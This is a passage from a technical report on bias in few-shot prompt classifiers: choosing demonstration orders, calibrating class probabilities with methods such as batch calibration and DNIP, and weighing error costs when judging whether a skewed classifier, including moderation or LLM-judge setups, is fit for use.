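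The method picks the order with the smallest distance. When *Q* is the real shares of 90/10, an order whose average probabilities are 85/15 has a distance of 0.01 and one with 50/50 has a distance of 0.51, so the method picks the 85/15 order. If *Q* were an even split, it would pick the 50/50 order.

The team tested this on 13 benchmarks and nine models with 0.8 to 13 billion parameters, using eight demonstrations, 24 random orders and 256 unlabelled texts. The table shows average accuracy for LLaMA-13B:

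| How the orders were chosen | Balanced benchmarks | Unbalanced benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Most even probabilities on an empty input | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| GlobalE on the unlabelled texts | 85.1% | 62.4% |
| Most even average probabilities on those texts | 85.5% | 62.5% |
| Average probabilities closest to the real shares | 85.4% | 64.2% |
| Best orders, chosen with labels | 85.9% | 66.7% |

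Knowing the real label shares helped only on the unbalanced benchmarks, as expected. GlobalE still beat a random order there on average, probably because bad orders often produce predictions that are more lopsided than the data. The results for known shares are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues took the shares from the true labels of the same 256 texts. In practice, someone building a classifier would have to rely on past records or an expert's estimate.

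GlobalE failed most clearly on a benchmark of offensive tweets, where LLaMA-13B scored 64.6% with random orders, 56.2% with GlobalE and 68.4% with orders chosen to match the known label shares. But these accuracies may be misleading. The smaller LLaMA-7B also scored 68.4% with its best orders, and 68.3% with random ones. Such close scores would make sense if 68.4% of the test tweets were harmless and the models labeled nearly every tweet neutral. Matching the known shares allows this because it uses average probabilities, not predictions. An order that gives every tweet a 68% probability of being neutral would match the shares but label no tweets offensive. The GlobalE order may well have identified more offensive tweets despite its lower accuracy.

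Matching the predicted class shares to the known ones instead would not remove the problem, because it would favour a classifier like the invented prompt A, whose predicted shares looked right although it missed most injury reports. Known class shares can be used to rule out grossly skewed orders, but checking whether the right texts end up in each class requires labelled texts.

### Searching with labelled texts

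The builder can use a development set (labelled texts reserved for making choices) to try several orders and keep the most accurate. Li and colleagues did this with 128 random orders, ten sets of demonstrations and 1,000 development texts, then measured the chosen order on separate test texts. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and the gains levelled off at around 250 development texts.

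The 98% overstates the benefit of choosing an order, because an average order already does fairly well. Across the 12 models and three benchmarks (topic, location and encyclopedia) with detailed results for all 128 orders, the average order scored 54.2%, the chosen order 58.8% and the best order 59.8%. The average order therefore reached 91% of the best accuracy without any search. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31 points on DBpedia, but most gains were much smaller, and Gemma 7B did slightly worse there with the chosen order than with an average one.

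Li and colleagues selected for overall accuracy on balanced data and published no class-level results. A builder who cares about rare classes can run the same search but choose by balanced accuracy, or by accuracy on the class that matters most, though this takes more labels. If 250 texts cover 14 classes equally, each class has about 18, and an accuracy of 70% on one class has a standard error of 11 points, so the order that scores best on that class may do so by chance.

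Luck also inflates the winning order's score. At 75% accuracy, a score measured on 250 texts has a standard error of 2.7 points. If 32 orders were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score nearly six points above average by chance. The actual inflation is smaller because different orders make many of the same mistakes, but the builder still needs fresh texts to measure the winning order's accuracy.

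It is fair to ask whether 250 labelled texts would be better spent on something else. They could serve as:

- A test set for measuring each class, which every builder needs anyway.
- Extra demonstrations. Order matters less in long, well-mixed classification prompts.
- A pool for similarity retrieval.
- Data for adjusting the class probabilities, or for fine-tuning a small model.

*kNN Prompting* (2023) labels a new text by finding the labelled texts closest to it in the model's representation. When the labels are uneven, this method predicts common classes too often because they have more texts that could be close. Averaging each class's texts into a single reference point solved this problem without hurting performance on balanced data.

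None of these studies compares all the options using the same number of labelled texts. Measuring results for each class under a few trial orders should probably come first, because it shows whether there is a problem to fix. An order search makes most sense when those results differ greatly between orders. Changing the model means repeating the search, but the labelled texts remain useful.

### Averaging over several orders

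Instead of choosing one order, the builder can classify each text under several and average the class probabilities. With *R* orders,

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} p(y \mid x, \pi_r).$$

Suppose an email has log-odds of 0.5 in favour of Complaint, and recency bias adds 1 when a complaint comes last and subtracts 1 when a question does. The two prompts give Complaint probabilities of 82% and 38%, which average to 60% and give the right label. Averaging works best if each class comes last equally often among the chosen orders. When the model returns only a written label, a majority vote can replace the average. Disagreement between orders also identifies borderline texts that a person could check.

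Averaging predictions across orders can't remove a bias that every order shares, such as a preference for the word "Complaint" or the effect of an uneven label mix. There is also less evidence for this method than the papers' use of "average" suggests, because Lu et al., Xu et al. and Li et al. all report the mean accuracy of several orders, not the accuracy of their combined predictions.

The main drawback is cost. This table assumes 10,000 emails to classify, 24 candidate orders for the methods without labels, 24 invented probe texts for GlobalE, and 32 candidate orders for the search with labels:

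| Method | Extra data | Needs class probabilities | Calls to choose the order | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | None | No | 0 | 10,000 |
| Empty input | None | Yes | 24 | 10,024 |
| GlobalE | None | No | 600 | 10,600 |
| Known class shares | 256 unlabelled texts and the shares | Yes | 6,144 | 16,144 |
| Development-set search | 250 labelled texts | No | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Averaging over four orders | None | Only to average probabilities | 0 | 40,000 |

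Averaging over four orders adds three calls per email, so after about 2,700 emails it has used more calls than the development-set search. It suits small jobs without labelled data. The search is better suited to a classifier that runs every day, because its calls are spread over many more texts.

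## Correcting the class probabilities

Choosing and ordering demonstrations carefully can shrink a skew, but some skews survive every arrangement, such as the pull of "circle" over "square". A builder who can read the class probabilities has another option, which is to leave the prompt alone and adjust its output. This is calibration. Almost every version estimates how far the prompt leans toward each class *y*, whatever the text, and subtracts that lean, *b<sub>y</sub>*:

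$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[\log p(y \mid x, C) - b_y\bigr].$$

The lean is the same for every text, so subtracting it moves the dividing line between classes without improving the evidence the model takes from each text. That is often enough. With one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found GPT-3 so inclined toward Positive that the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. A cut-off of 68% gave 94% accuracy on the same reviews. They needed the true labels to find that cut-off, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate the lean with fewer labels or none:

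| Method | Source of the estimate | Labelled texts beyond the prompt | Extra calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Placeholders such as "N/A" | None | 3 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's texts | None | 20 |
| Batch calibration | The texts to classify | None | None |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The demonstrations | None | One per demonstration |
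| RBCorr | A sample with equal classes | About 100 | About 100 |
| DNIP | A search for the best class weights | 10 to 10,000 | One per labelled text |

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues introduced the simplest method together with the biases themselves:

1. Put a content-free input where the text would go and record the class probabilities. They average over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.
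2. Divide each class probability for a real text by the content-free probability of that class.
3. Rescale the results to add up to one and choose the highest.

Given "N/A" as the input, their two-review prompt produced probabilities of 0.618 for Positive and 0.382 for Negative. Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.890 and 1.178, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57, so the prediction changes to Negative. With this correction, the prediction is Positive only if the original Positive probability is above 61.8%.

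The method needs no data, but it assumes that a placeholder deserves equal probabilities and that the prompt leans as far on real texts as on the placeholder. For GPT-3 this worked well on some tasks. These are average accuracies with four demonstrations, with the standard deviation over five sets of demonstrations in brackets:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 2.7B, before | After | GPT-3 175B, before | After |
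|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.3% (8.3) | 71.1% (8.5) | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| TREC | 25.8% (11.5) | 38.6% (13.2) | 60.2% (7.6) | 69.7% (1.4) |
| CB | 43.5% (11.9) | 54.2% (4.7) | 45.2% (19.4) | 60.7% (6.7) |
| RTE | 44.0% (1.4) | 54.5% (4.7) | 58.7% (11.9) | 60.4% (8.1) |
| SST-2 | 59.1% (10.2) | 79.9% (7.8) | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
| DBpedia | 61.0% (12.8) | 66.0% (7.5) | 84.6% (5.8) | 86.9% (4.0) |

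For the largest model on AG News, the correction did nearly as well as the best possible class weights, which the team found by fitting them to the validation labels. On RTE, it changed the large model's accuracy by less than two points in either direction, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The small model gained ten points on RTE, but changing the class weights can't help much when a model barely tells the classes apart, and its corrected accuracy of 54.5% was hardly better than always giving the more common answer.

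In Zhao and colleagues' table, the small model's accuracy drops from no demonstrations to one in four cases, and calibration removes the drop only for DBpedia, although they say it does so in three of the four. After calibration, accuracy still fell from 63.2% to 59.6% on AG News, from 38.8% to 36.8% on TREC and from 50.0% to 33.0% on CB.

Calibration also leaves much of the order sensitivity in place. Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orders after applying the same kind of correction. The bracketed values in the table can't show this because they combine the effects of choosing and ordering demonstrations. Reordering can change how the model interprets individual texts as well as its overall preference for certain labels, and shifting the scores by the same amount for every text can correct only that overall preference.

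In the 279-task survey, Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration improved the performance of instruction-tuned models little or not at all and made their label bias substantially worse. They suspect that placeholders like "N/A" are too unlike the inputs these models saw in training. If so, a model's response to a placeholder is a poor guide to its response to an ordinary email.

### Random words from the task

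Domain-context calibration, by Fei and colleagues, replaces the placeholder with strings of random task words, which they also use to detect bias from the subject matter. It divides each class probability by that class's average probability over 20 such strings. The method assumes that the random words trigger this bias but carry no information about the correct class.

On three tweet-detection tasks where GPT-J associates the subject matter strongly with one label, the difference is large. These are average macro-F1 scores:

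| Model and demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, eight | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

(The last model is a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.)

Fei and colleagues traced the advantage to several changes. A single random English word worked better than "N/A", a string of realistic length worked better still, and words from the task's own texts improved results much further. Across 24 datasets, their method raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 by 20%.

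Correcting with random words helped less in Reif and Schwartz's survey. It improved performance with few or no demonstrations, but mostly failed to reduce bias in instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. The assumption that random words are unrelated to the class can also be wrong. If nine in ten emails are questions, most of the random words come from questions, and the method counts the model's lean toward Question as bias even though the words partly justify it.

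Both methods can sharply reduce accuracy when the model has to compare two texts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested them on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They used PaLM 2-S, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one demonstration per class. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9% with contextual calibration and to 65.6% with domain-context calibration. The team attributes the first drop to using "N/A" as both the question and the answer, which the model takes as a good match. Placeholders may therefore be risky when classifying other pairs, such as a customer's email and a draft reply.

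### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues estimate the lean from the real texts instead. Batch calibration takes *M* unlabelled texts, averages each label's log probability and subtracts the average:

$$b_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(y \mid x_m, C).$$

Suppose four emails have log-odds of 3.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of Complaint, so the model labels all four as complaints. Subtracting the mean log-odds, 1.5, gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.7 and −1.3, so the last two become questions. The correction needs no extra model calls, because the classifier has to process these texts anyway.

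The average can come from the whole test set or be updated as texts arrive. For a running average, the new estimate after *n* batches is *n*/(*n* + 1) times the old one plus 1/(*n* + 1) times the average of the next batch. About ten texts were enough for strong performance on the tasks the team examined. With a running estimate, however, the same email could get one label on Monday and another on Friday. Someone who has to explain individual decisions would do better to estimate the lean once and keep it fixed.

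Over 13 tasks, most of them comparisons between texts, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration also made the choice of label words matter less. Across ten pairs of label words, some of them emoji, PaLM 2-S's accuracy on RTE ranged from 65.3% to 81.2% before correction and from 70.0% to 84.1% after. All but two of the corrected accuracies were at least 80%. Reordering four demonstrations made little difference to the corrected results on RTE, though this is only one task.

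In the label-collapse tests, batch calibration did far better than the methods based on artificial inputs. Guo and Yuan tried several corrections on 86 settings with eight demonstrations, of which 45 had collapsed onto one label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and pushed 2 of the 41 others out of balance. Domain-context calibration also repaired 16. Batch calibration rebalanced all 45. (A setting counts as balanced here if each label gets between 20% and 80% of the answers.)

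The placeholders usually failed because the model was less biased on them than on real texts. In the 38 most severe collapses, the model always favoured the same label on placeholders as on real texts. But contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 in which the bias on placeholders was less than 0.55 times the average bias on real texts. If the log-odds for the favoured label average 6 on real texts and 3 on placeholders, the correction leaves log-odds of 3, and the model still gives that label a 95% probability on a typical text.

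Batch calibration rebalanced the predictions in all 45 settings, but subtracting the average log-odds almost guarantees that predictions fall on both sides of zero. Even a model that learned nothing from the texts would then assign labels roughly at random and in balanced numbers, so accuracy is the better test. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 settings and reached 89% or more in 25. In the nine settings where it did not recover, the corrected log-odds held no usable information about the class. On three further pairs of label words, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed settings but restored accuracy in only 207.

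The gap between the methods widened with four classes. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed settings, and contextual calibration repaired 49. However, the tests suited batch calibration because Guo and Yuan used equal numbers of texts per class in the two-class experiments. They see batch calibration more as a way to locate the bias than as a fix for a deployed classifier, because it depends on which texts are in the batch.

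### When the batch has uneven classes

The average log-odds of Complaint over unlabelled texts is lower when the prompt biases the model towards questions, and also when many of the texts really are questions. The average doesn't show how much each cause contributes, so batch calibration removes the effect of both.

Suppose that without any bias, the log-odds of Complaint average 2 for complaints and −2 for questions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a bell-shaped spread. The classifier then gets 98% of each class right. In a batch with 90% questions, the average is −1.6. Subtracting it moves the typical question from −2 to −0.4, and about 35% of questions end up labelled Complaint. The table shows overall accuracy on that inbox, with and without a bias that adds 3 to every email:

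| Source of the correction | No bias | Bias of 3 toward Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 24% |
| A batch with 90% questions | 69% | 69% |
| A sample with equal classes | 98% | 98% |

Batch calibration is therefore worth using when the bias is large but not when it is small. Results on CB, whose classes are very uneven, fit this pattern. With one demonstration per class, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on CB by 32 points, from 45.7%. Without demonstrations, it lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 85.7%. CB has only 56 test texts, so that loss is ten texts, and the uneven classes may not be the only cause.

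Zhou and colleagues also offer an adjustable version for users with some labelled texts. It multiplies the lean by a strength between −5 and 5, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full one, and keeps the strength that gives the best accuracy on the labelled texts. With 128 labelled texts per class, average accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 75.3%, though the gain on CB was larger, from 75.0% to 83.9%. A single strength can shrink an excessive correction, but with three or more classes it can't fix wrong proportions between the classes' corrections.

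Prototypical calibration, an older method, tries to separate the model's bias from the true class mix. It fits one bell-shaped cluster per class to the model's outputs and labels each text by its cluster. Clusters of different sizes would show that some classes are more common than others. In practice the fit was unstable. Zhou and colleagues found that it needed more than 500 unlabelled texts to settle. On BoolQ with PaLM 2-L, its accuracy was 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, compared with 90.0% without correction.

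### Calibrating on the demonstrations

Every few-shot prompt already contains a few real texts with known labels. The obstacle to calibrating on them is that the model could copy each answer from the prompt. Leave-one-out calibration, by Reif and Schwartz, gets around this by removing each demonstration in turn and classifying its text with the others as the prompt. It averages the results within each true class, then across classes:

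$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|D_\ell|}\sum_{i \in D_\ell} p(y \mid x_i, C_{-i}).$$

Here *D<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the set of demonstrations with label *ℓ*, *N* is the number of classes, and *C<sub>−i</sub>* is the prompt without demonstration *i*. The correction divides by these averages, as in contextual calibration.

Averaging within each class first, and then across the classes, prevents an uneven prompt from distorting the estimate. Suppose a prompt has six questions and two complaints, and the average probability of Complaint is 0.50 for the questions and 0.90 for the complaints. Averaging by class gives 0.70, while a plain average over the eight texts gives 0.60. If an email has a 0.65 probability of Complaint, correcting with the class average changes its label to Question, while correcting with the plain average leaves it as Complaint.

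With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration clearly beat contextual and domain-context calibration on performance and on both measures of bias, including in instruction-tuned models. With four demonstrations, it often did about as well as the better of the two. RSD remained considerable even after leave-one-out calibration.

Removing a demonstration also changes the label mix. In a prompt with four questions and four complaints, the model classifies each complaint with three complaints and four questions as examples, and each question with three questions and four complaints. In a balanced prompt, the resulting biases should roughly cancel in the average. The problem is worse for a class with a single demonstration, because removing it leaves the class with no examples, and Liu's experiments show that some models then almost entirely stop predicting that label. This is another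 reason to include at least two examples per class.

Reif and Schwartz also compared leave-one-out calibration with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They trained on 16 further labelled examples for each prompt. LoRA performed slightly better than leave-one-out calibration but left more bias by both measures. It lowered RSD in every setting and raised BiasScore, so it evened out the predictions but made the average probabilities more lopsided.

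### A small labelled sample with equal classes

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses the batch calibration formula with a different sample. It averages the log probabilities over about 100 labelled texts, with the same number from each class, and uses that average to correct the probabilities for all other texts. It uses the labels only to balance the sample. Balancing keeps uneven class proportions from being mistaken for bias, provided that the sampled texts resemble the rest of their class.

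They tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. The table shows results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with an instruction and two demonstrations. The bAbI questions used here are yes/no questions about short stories, the SNLI task is to judge how one statement relates to another, and the MMLU questions have four options.

| Task | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
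|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The instruction-tuned version gained less from every method because it was less biased to begin with. Its largest gain was about six points, from RBCorr. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the distance between the share of answers each label receives and an even split, and RBCorr usually reduced it the most. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy more than RBCorr did, but it lowered that distance only from 0.33 to 0.30, while RBCorr lowered it to 0.11.

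RBCorr and batch calibration had similar results overall, as expected, because every test set had the same number of texts in each class. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main advantage of a balanced sample, which should appear when some classes are more common than others in the real texts. The reasoning behind that advantage is strong, but a direct comparison on such texts would be more convincing.

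A correction usually works only for the setup that produced it. Bhatt and Ivanova applied each correction to another model of the same family, another prompt format or another dataset with the same kind of question. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. By this measure, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. Because each new prompt needs a new calibration, these methods are awkward to combine with similarity retrieval, which produces a new prompt for every text. Contextual calibration would then add three model calls per text, and leave-one-out calibration with eight demonstrations would add eight.

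Equal classes in the calibration sample also give a clean starting point for restoring the real class frequencies. If *π<sub>y</sub>* is the true share of class *y*, and *p̃* the corrected probability, then

$$p_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_y\,\tilde{p}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{y'}\,\tilde{p}(y' \mid x)}.$$

This is the same use of Bayes' rule that lowered an 80% chance of an injury report to 17%, and it has the same drawback for a user whose main worry is missed injuries. It also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model is heavily overconfident, the correction will change few of its answers.

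### Searching for the best class weights

Removing an average lean does not guarantee equal class accuracies. Suppose that after a perfect correction, complaints average log-odds of 2 and questions average −2, but the questions' log-odds vary three times as much. Then 98% of complaints but only 75% of questions fall on the correct side of zero. A builder with labelled texts can instead search directly for the threshold that gives the best class accuracies.

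DNIP, by Lin and You, does this by giving each class a weight and multiplying the class probability by it. The weights come from a fixed scale, typically 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 1. If Business has a probability of 0.6 and Tech 0.3, weights of 0.4 and 1.0 turn these into 0.24 and 0.30, and Tech wins. The search minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \beta \cdot \text{COBias} - \tau \sum_{j}\log\frac{f(\hat{y}=j,\; y=j)}{f(\hat{y}=j)\,f(y=j)}.$$

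Each *f* is a share of the labelled texts, so the last term is larger when predictions of a class match its true members more often than chance would. The constants *β* and *τ* set the balance between the goals. There are too many combinations of weights to try them all (30<sup>14</sup> for DBpedia), so Lin and You use simulated annealing, which changes one weight at a time and occasionally accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The search took 3 to 43 minutes per dataset.

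In the AG News matrix at the start of this report, Llama-2-13B correctly classified only 235 of 1,240 Tech stories. DNIP raised that number to 1,040. Correct Business predictions fell from 1,167 to 1,028, while World and Sports hardly changed, and overall accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. With one demonstration, average accuracy across the seven benchmarks rose from 59.4% to 69.2%, and COBias fell from 40.5 to 14.3.

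DNIP can even out class accuracies while leaving them all low. On DDI, it raised overall accuracy from 7.2% to 40.4% and brought every class to between 32% and 42%. COBias fell to 7.5, but the classifier still got most texts of every class wrong. Reducing COBias can also lower overall accuracy. On PubMedQA with five demonstrations, COBias fell from 52.2 to 9.6 while accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 59.9%. When Lin and You removed the COBias term from the objective, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose to more than 75%, but COBias fell by only 13 points. Users have to decide how much overall accuracy a more even classifier is worth, and they do so when they choose *β*, although it looks like a purely technical setting.

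A class weight applies equally to every text, as the earlier corrections do. FuRud, a later method by the same researchers, replaces the weight with a curve whose effect depends on the class's probability for the given text. The curve can, for example, reduce a class's very high probabilities and leave its moderate ones unchanged. For each class, the search picks one curve from a set of candidates known as fuzzy membership functions. DCS, which Lin and colleagues propose in their paper on ensemble debiasing, uses either a weight or a curve for each class, depending on which gives a better value of the objective.

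With one demonstration, DCS raised Llama-2-13B's average accuracy from 59.4% to 72.2%, three points higher than DNIP, and lowered COBias from 40.5 to 15.0, about the same as DNIP. The extra freedom of using curves instead of weights should matter mainly with three or more classes. With two classes, any pair of curves that rise steadily with the probability produces a single cut-off, which a weight could also produce.

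### Comparing methods that use different amounts of data

Lin and You report that DNIP beat batch calibration on both accuracy and COBias. The comparison is uneven, because DNIP learned its weights from labelled training texts, up to about 9,500 per dataset, while batch calibration used no labels. DNIP also minimises COBias directly, so a low COBias on similar test texts is largely expected. Batch calibration is designed to even out average scores across classes, which is only loosely related to COBias.

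How fair the comparison is depends heavily on the amount of labelled data. With ten labelled texts, DNIP reduced COBias by 9% to 72%, depending on the benchmark. With 100, the reduction was 57%, and accuracy levelled off at around 500. On some benchmarks, COBias fell markedly again only with thousands of texts. Someone with 100 labelled texts should therefore not expect the headline figures. With 9,500, there are other options, including fine-tuning a small model.

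A fair test would give RBCorr, DNIP, DCS and LoRA the same 100 or 500 labelled texts and compare their class accuracies on new texts. Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to start with the simplest method. A balanced sample of about 100 texts can be used to estimate the model's bias, and a second labelled sample to check whether accuracy is still low for any class after correction. If it is, searching for weights on the first sample requires no further model calls, because the class probabilities have already been computed. As with a search over orders, the second sample must not be used to choose the weights.

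### When the provider hides the probabilities

All of these corrections need a probability for every class, but some commercial models return probabilities for only the most likely tokens or, like OpenAI's reasoning models, none at all. Lin and You could not apply DNIP to ChatGPT for this reason, but they still saw the skew in its written answers on DDI, where it recognised only 17% of the Negative texts. Access can differ between two models from the same company and can change with a new version. Sending a test request to the exact model before planning around calibration would show which probabilities it returns.

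A truncated list is sometimes enough to determine the answer, because a label word missing from the list can't be more probable than the last token on it. Suppose Complaint has a probability of 0.9, Question is missing, and the last listed token has a probability of 0.0005. The log-odds of Complaint over Question are then at least 7.5, so a correction of 3 would not change the answer, whatever Question's exact probability is.

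If the model returns only text, the builder can estimate the probabilities by running the same prompt many times with the model's normal randomness switched on and counting the labels. Fifty runs estimate a probability of 80% with a standard error of about six percentage points. This method requires many model calls, and it works worst where a correction is most needed. If the log-odds are 5, the less likely label appears about once in 150 runs, so 50 runs will usually show none of it and leave nothing to adjust.

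Rechecking only the suspect labels takes less compute. Llama-2-13B's errors on AG News were mostly Tech stories labelled Business, so every text labelled Business could be classified again using a second prompt with only Business and Tech as options. This would add 2,129 calls for 5,000 texts. The second prompt will have its own biases and needs the same class-by-class test as the first.

Some users need only totals, such as the share of complaints in a month's mail, and totals are correctable without any probabilities. Let *r* be the share of complaints that the classifier labels Complaint, *f* the share of questions that it labels Complaint, and *s* the share of all emails that it labels Complaint. The true share is then

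$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{r - f}.$$

If labelled texts give *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and the classifier labels 42% of the month's mail as complaints, the true share is 20%. The estimate becomes unreliable when *r* and *f* are close together. It also corrects only the count, so questions misrouted to the complaints desk remain misrouted.

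## Judging whether a skewed classifier is fit for use

Balanced demonstrations and corrected probabilities rarely make a classifier equally accurate on every class. Whether the remaining gaps are acceptable depends on what happens to the texts it misclassifies. Labelling a sports story as Business does little harm, but if the classifier labels a customer's report of a kettle injury as a question, the dangerous kettle could stay on sale.

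### From error rates to costs

Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts a day, 200 of them abusive, and has to choose between two few-shot prompts. Prompt A catches 90% of the abusive posts and clears 90% of the others. Prompt B catches 60% and clears 98%. (They have nothing to do with the email prompts A and B.)

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts missed | 20 | 80 | 200 |
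| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 980 | 196 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 38% | |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

Prompt B is more accurate than prompt A, but flagging nothing is more accurate than either. Accuracy weights all errors equally, and with so few abusive posts it mostly measures how rarely a prompt flags anything.

Suppose instead that a missed abusive post costs *c<sub>m</sub>* and a wrong flag costs *c<sub>f</sub>*. Prompt A misses 60 fewer abusive posts than B and wrongly flags 784 more harmless ones. It is therefore the better choice if 60*c<sub>m</sub>* is greater than 784*c<sub>f</sub>*, which means that one missed abusive post is worse than about 13 wrong flags. Comparing both prompts with flagging nothing and flagging everything gives four ranges:

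| One missed abusive post is as bad as | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.6 wrong flags | Flag nothing |
| 1.6 to 13 wrong flags | Prompt B |
| 13 to 441 wrong flags | Prompt A |
| More than 441 wrong flags | Flag everything |

The website doesn't need an exact price for either error, only a view on which range it is in. The boundary between the prompts also depends on how common abuse is. If *π* is the share of posts that are abusive, *r* the share of abusive posts that a prompt catches and *f* the share of harmless posts that it flags, A is better when

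$$\frac{c_m}{c_f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{f_A-f_B}{r_A-r_B}.$$

With 2% abuse, the right-hand side is 49 × 0.08/0.30, or about 13. On a forum with 10% abuse it is 2.4, so A could be the better prompt there but not on the original site, even if each prompt's class accuracies are the same on both sites.

The harm done by a wrong flag depends on what happens to flagged posts. If the site deletes them automatically, someone loses a legitimate post. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each flag, reviewing A's 844 extra flags takes seven hours a day and catches 60 more abusive posts, which many sites would consider worthwhile. But if the moderators only have time for 400 posts and review A's flags in random order, they will find about 62 abusive posts, compared with 120 if they used B.

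The choice of metric can settle this question without anyone noticing. Balanced accuracy favours A (0.90 against 0.79) because, with 49 harmless posts for every abusive one, it counts one missed abusive post the same as 49 wrong flags. F1 on the abusive class favours B (0.47 against 0.26). *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which studies data with 3.7% harmful cases, rightly puts F1 on the harmful class ahead of accuracy. It then picks the way of handling the imbalance that gives the highest recall, using F1 only to break near-ties, which suits someone whose main concern is missed harm.

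If the site has access to the class probabilities, it can also adjust A's cut-off. If A's scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in both classes, raising the cut-off until A clears 98% of harmless posts would still let it catch about 69% of abuse. That beats B outright, so it helps to compare prompts at the same false-positive rate before weighing one kind of error against the other.

### Setting limits for each class

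Some users will find it easier to set a limit for each class, such as catching at least 85% of abuse while wrongly flagging at most 5% of harmless posts. Neither prompt meets both limits at its current cut-off. Users should set the limits before the test, since it is tempting to accept whatever the results are. The test also has to be large enough to show whether the limits are met. Catching 36 of 40 abusive posts doesn't establish that recall is at least 85%, because the 95% interval runs from 77% to 96%.

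*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) gives an example of a class too small to judge. Its detector sorts texts into safe, suspicious and malicious, and labels about 98% of 659 test records correctly. Only six of those records are suspicious, and the detector labels one of them correctly, so its recall on that class could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. It labels four of the other five malicious, which probably inconveniences a legitimate user but doesn't let an attack through. A test of this class should count suspicious texts labelled malicious separately from those labelled safe.

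An average over harmless texts can be misleading too. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector wrongly flags 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the underlying model, but 2.9% to 6.1% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A service whose users mostly write requests like those in Alpaca should plan for the higher rates.

When harmful texts are rare, a classifier's wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones even if it wrongly flags few harmless texts. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service caught 88.6% of harmful English texts and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of real messages were harmful, 58% of its flags would be correct, but this would fall to 6% if only one message in a thousand were harmful. Where the service made no wrong flags in a category, the audit sensibly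 used the upper end of the interval instead of zero, since no wrong flags in 100 harmless texts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. The service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 harmless texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones and none of 99 unrelated messages, so a test set full of easy harmless texts would make any classifier look safer than it is.

### A language model as a judge

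Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and this judge may itself be a few-shot classifier with the labels Yes and No. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, from November 2026, tests how lopsided examples affect such a judge. Llama 3.1 8B graded answers to questions about videos, with four graded examples in its prompt. The team varied the examples but kept the same 400 answers, 200 each from the benchmarks NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people also graded every answer, and a stronger language model settled their disagreements.

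On NExT-QA, the human consensus accepted 113 answers (56.5%) and rejected 87. The judge's results were:

| Labels of the four demonstrations | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 of 87 | 30 of 113 | 68.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 of 87 | 42 of 113 | 59.0% |
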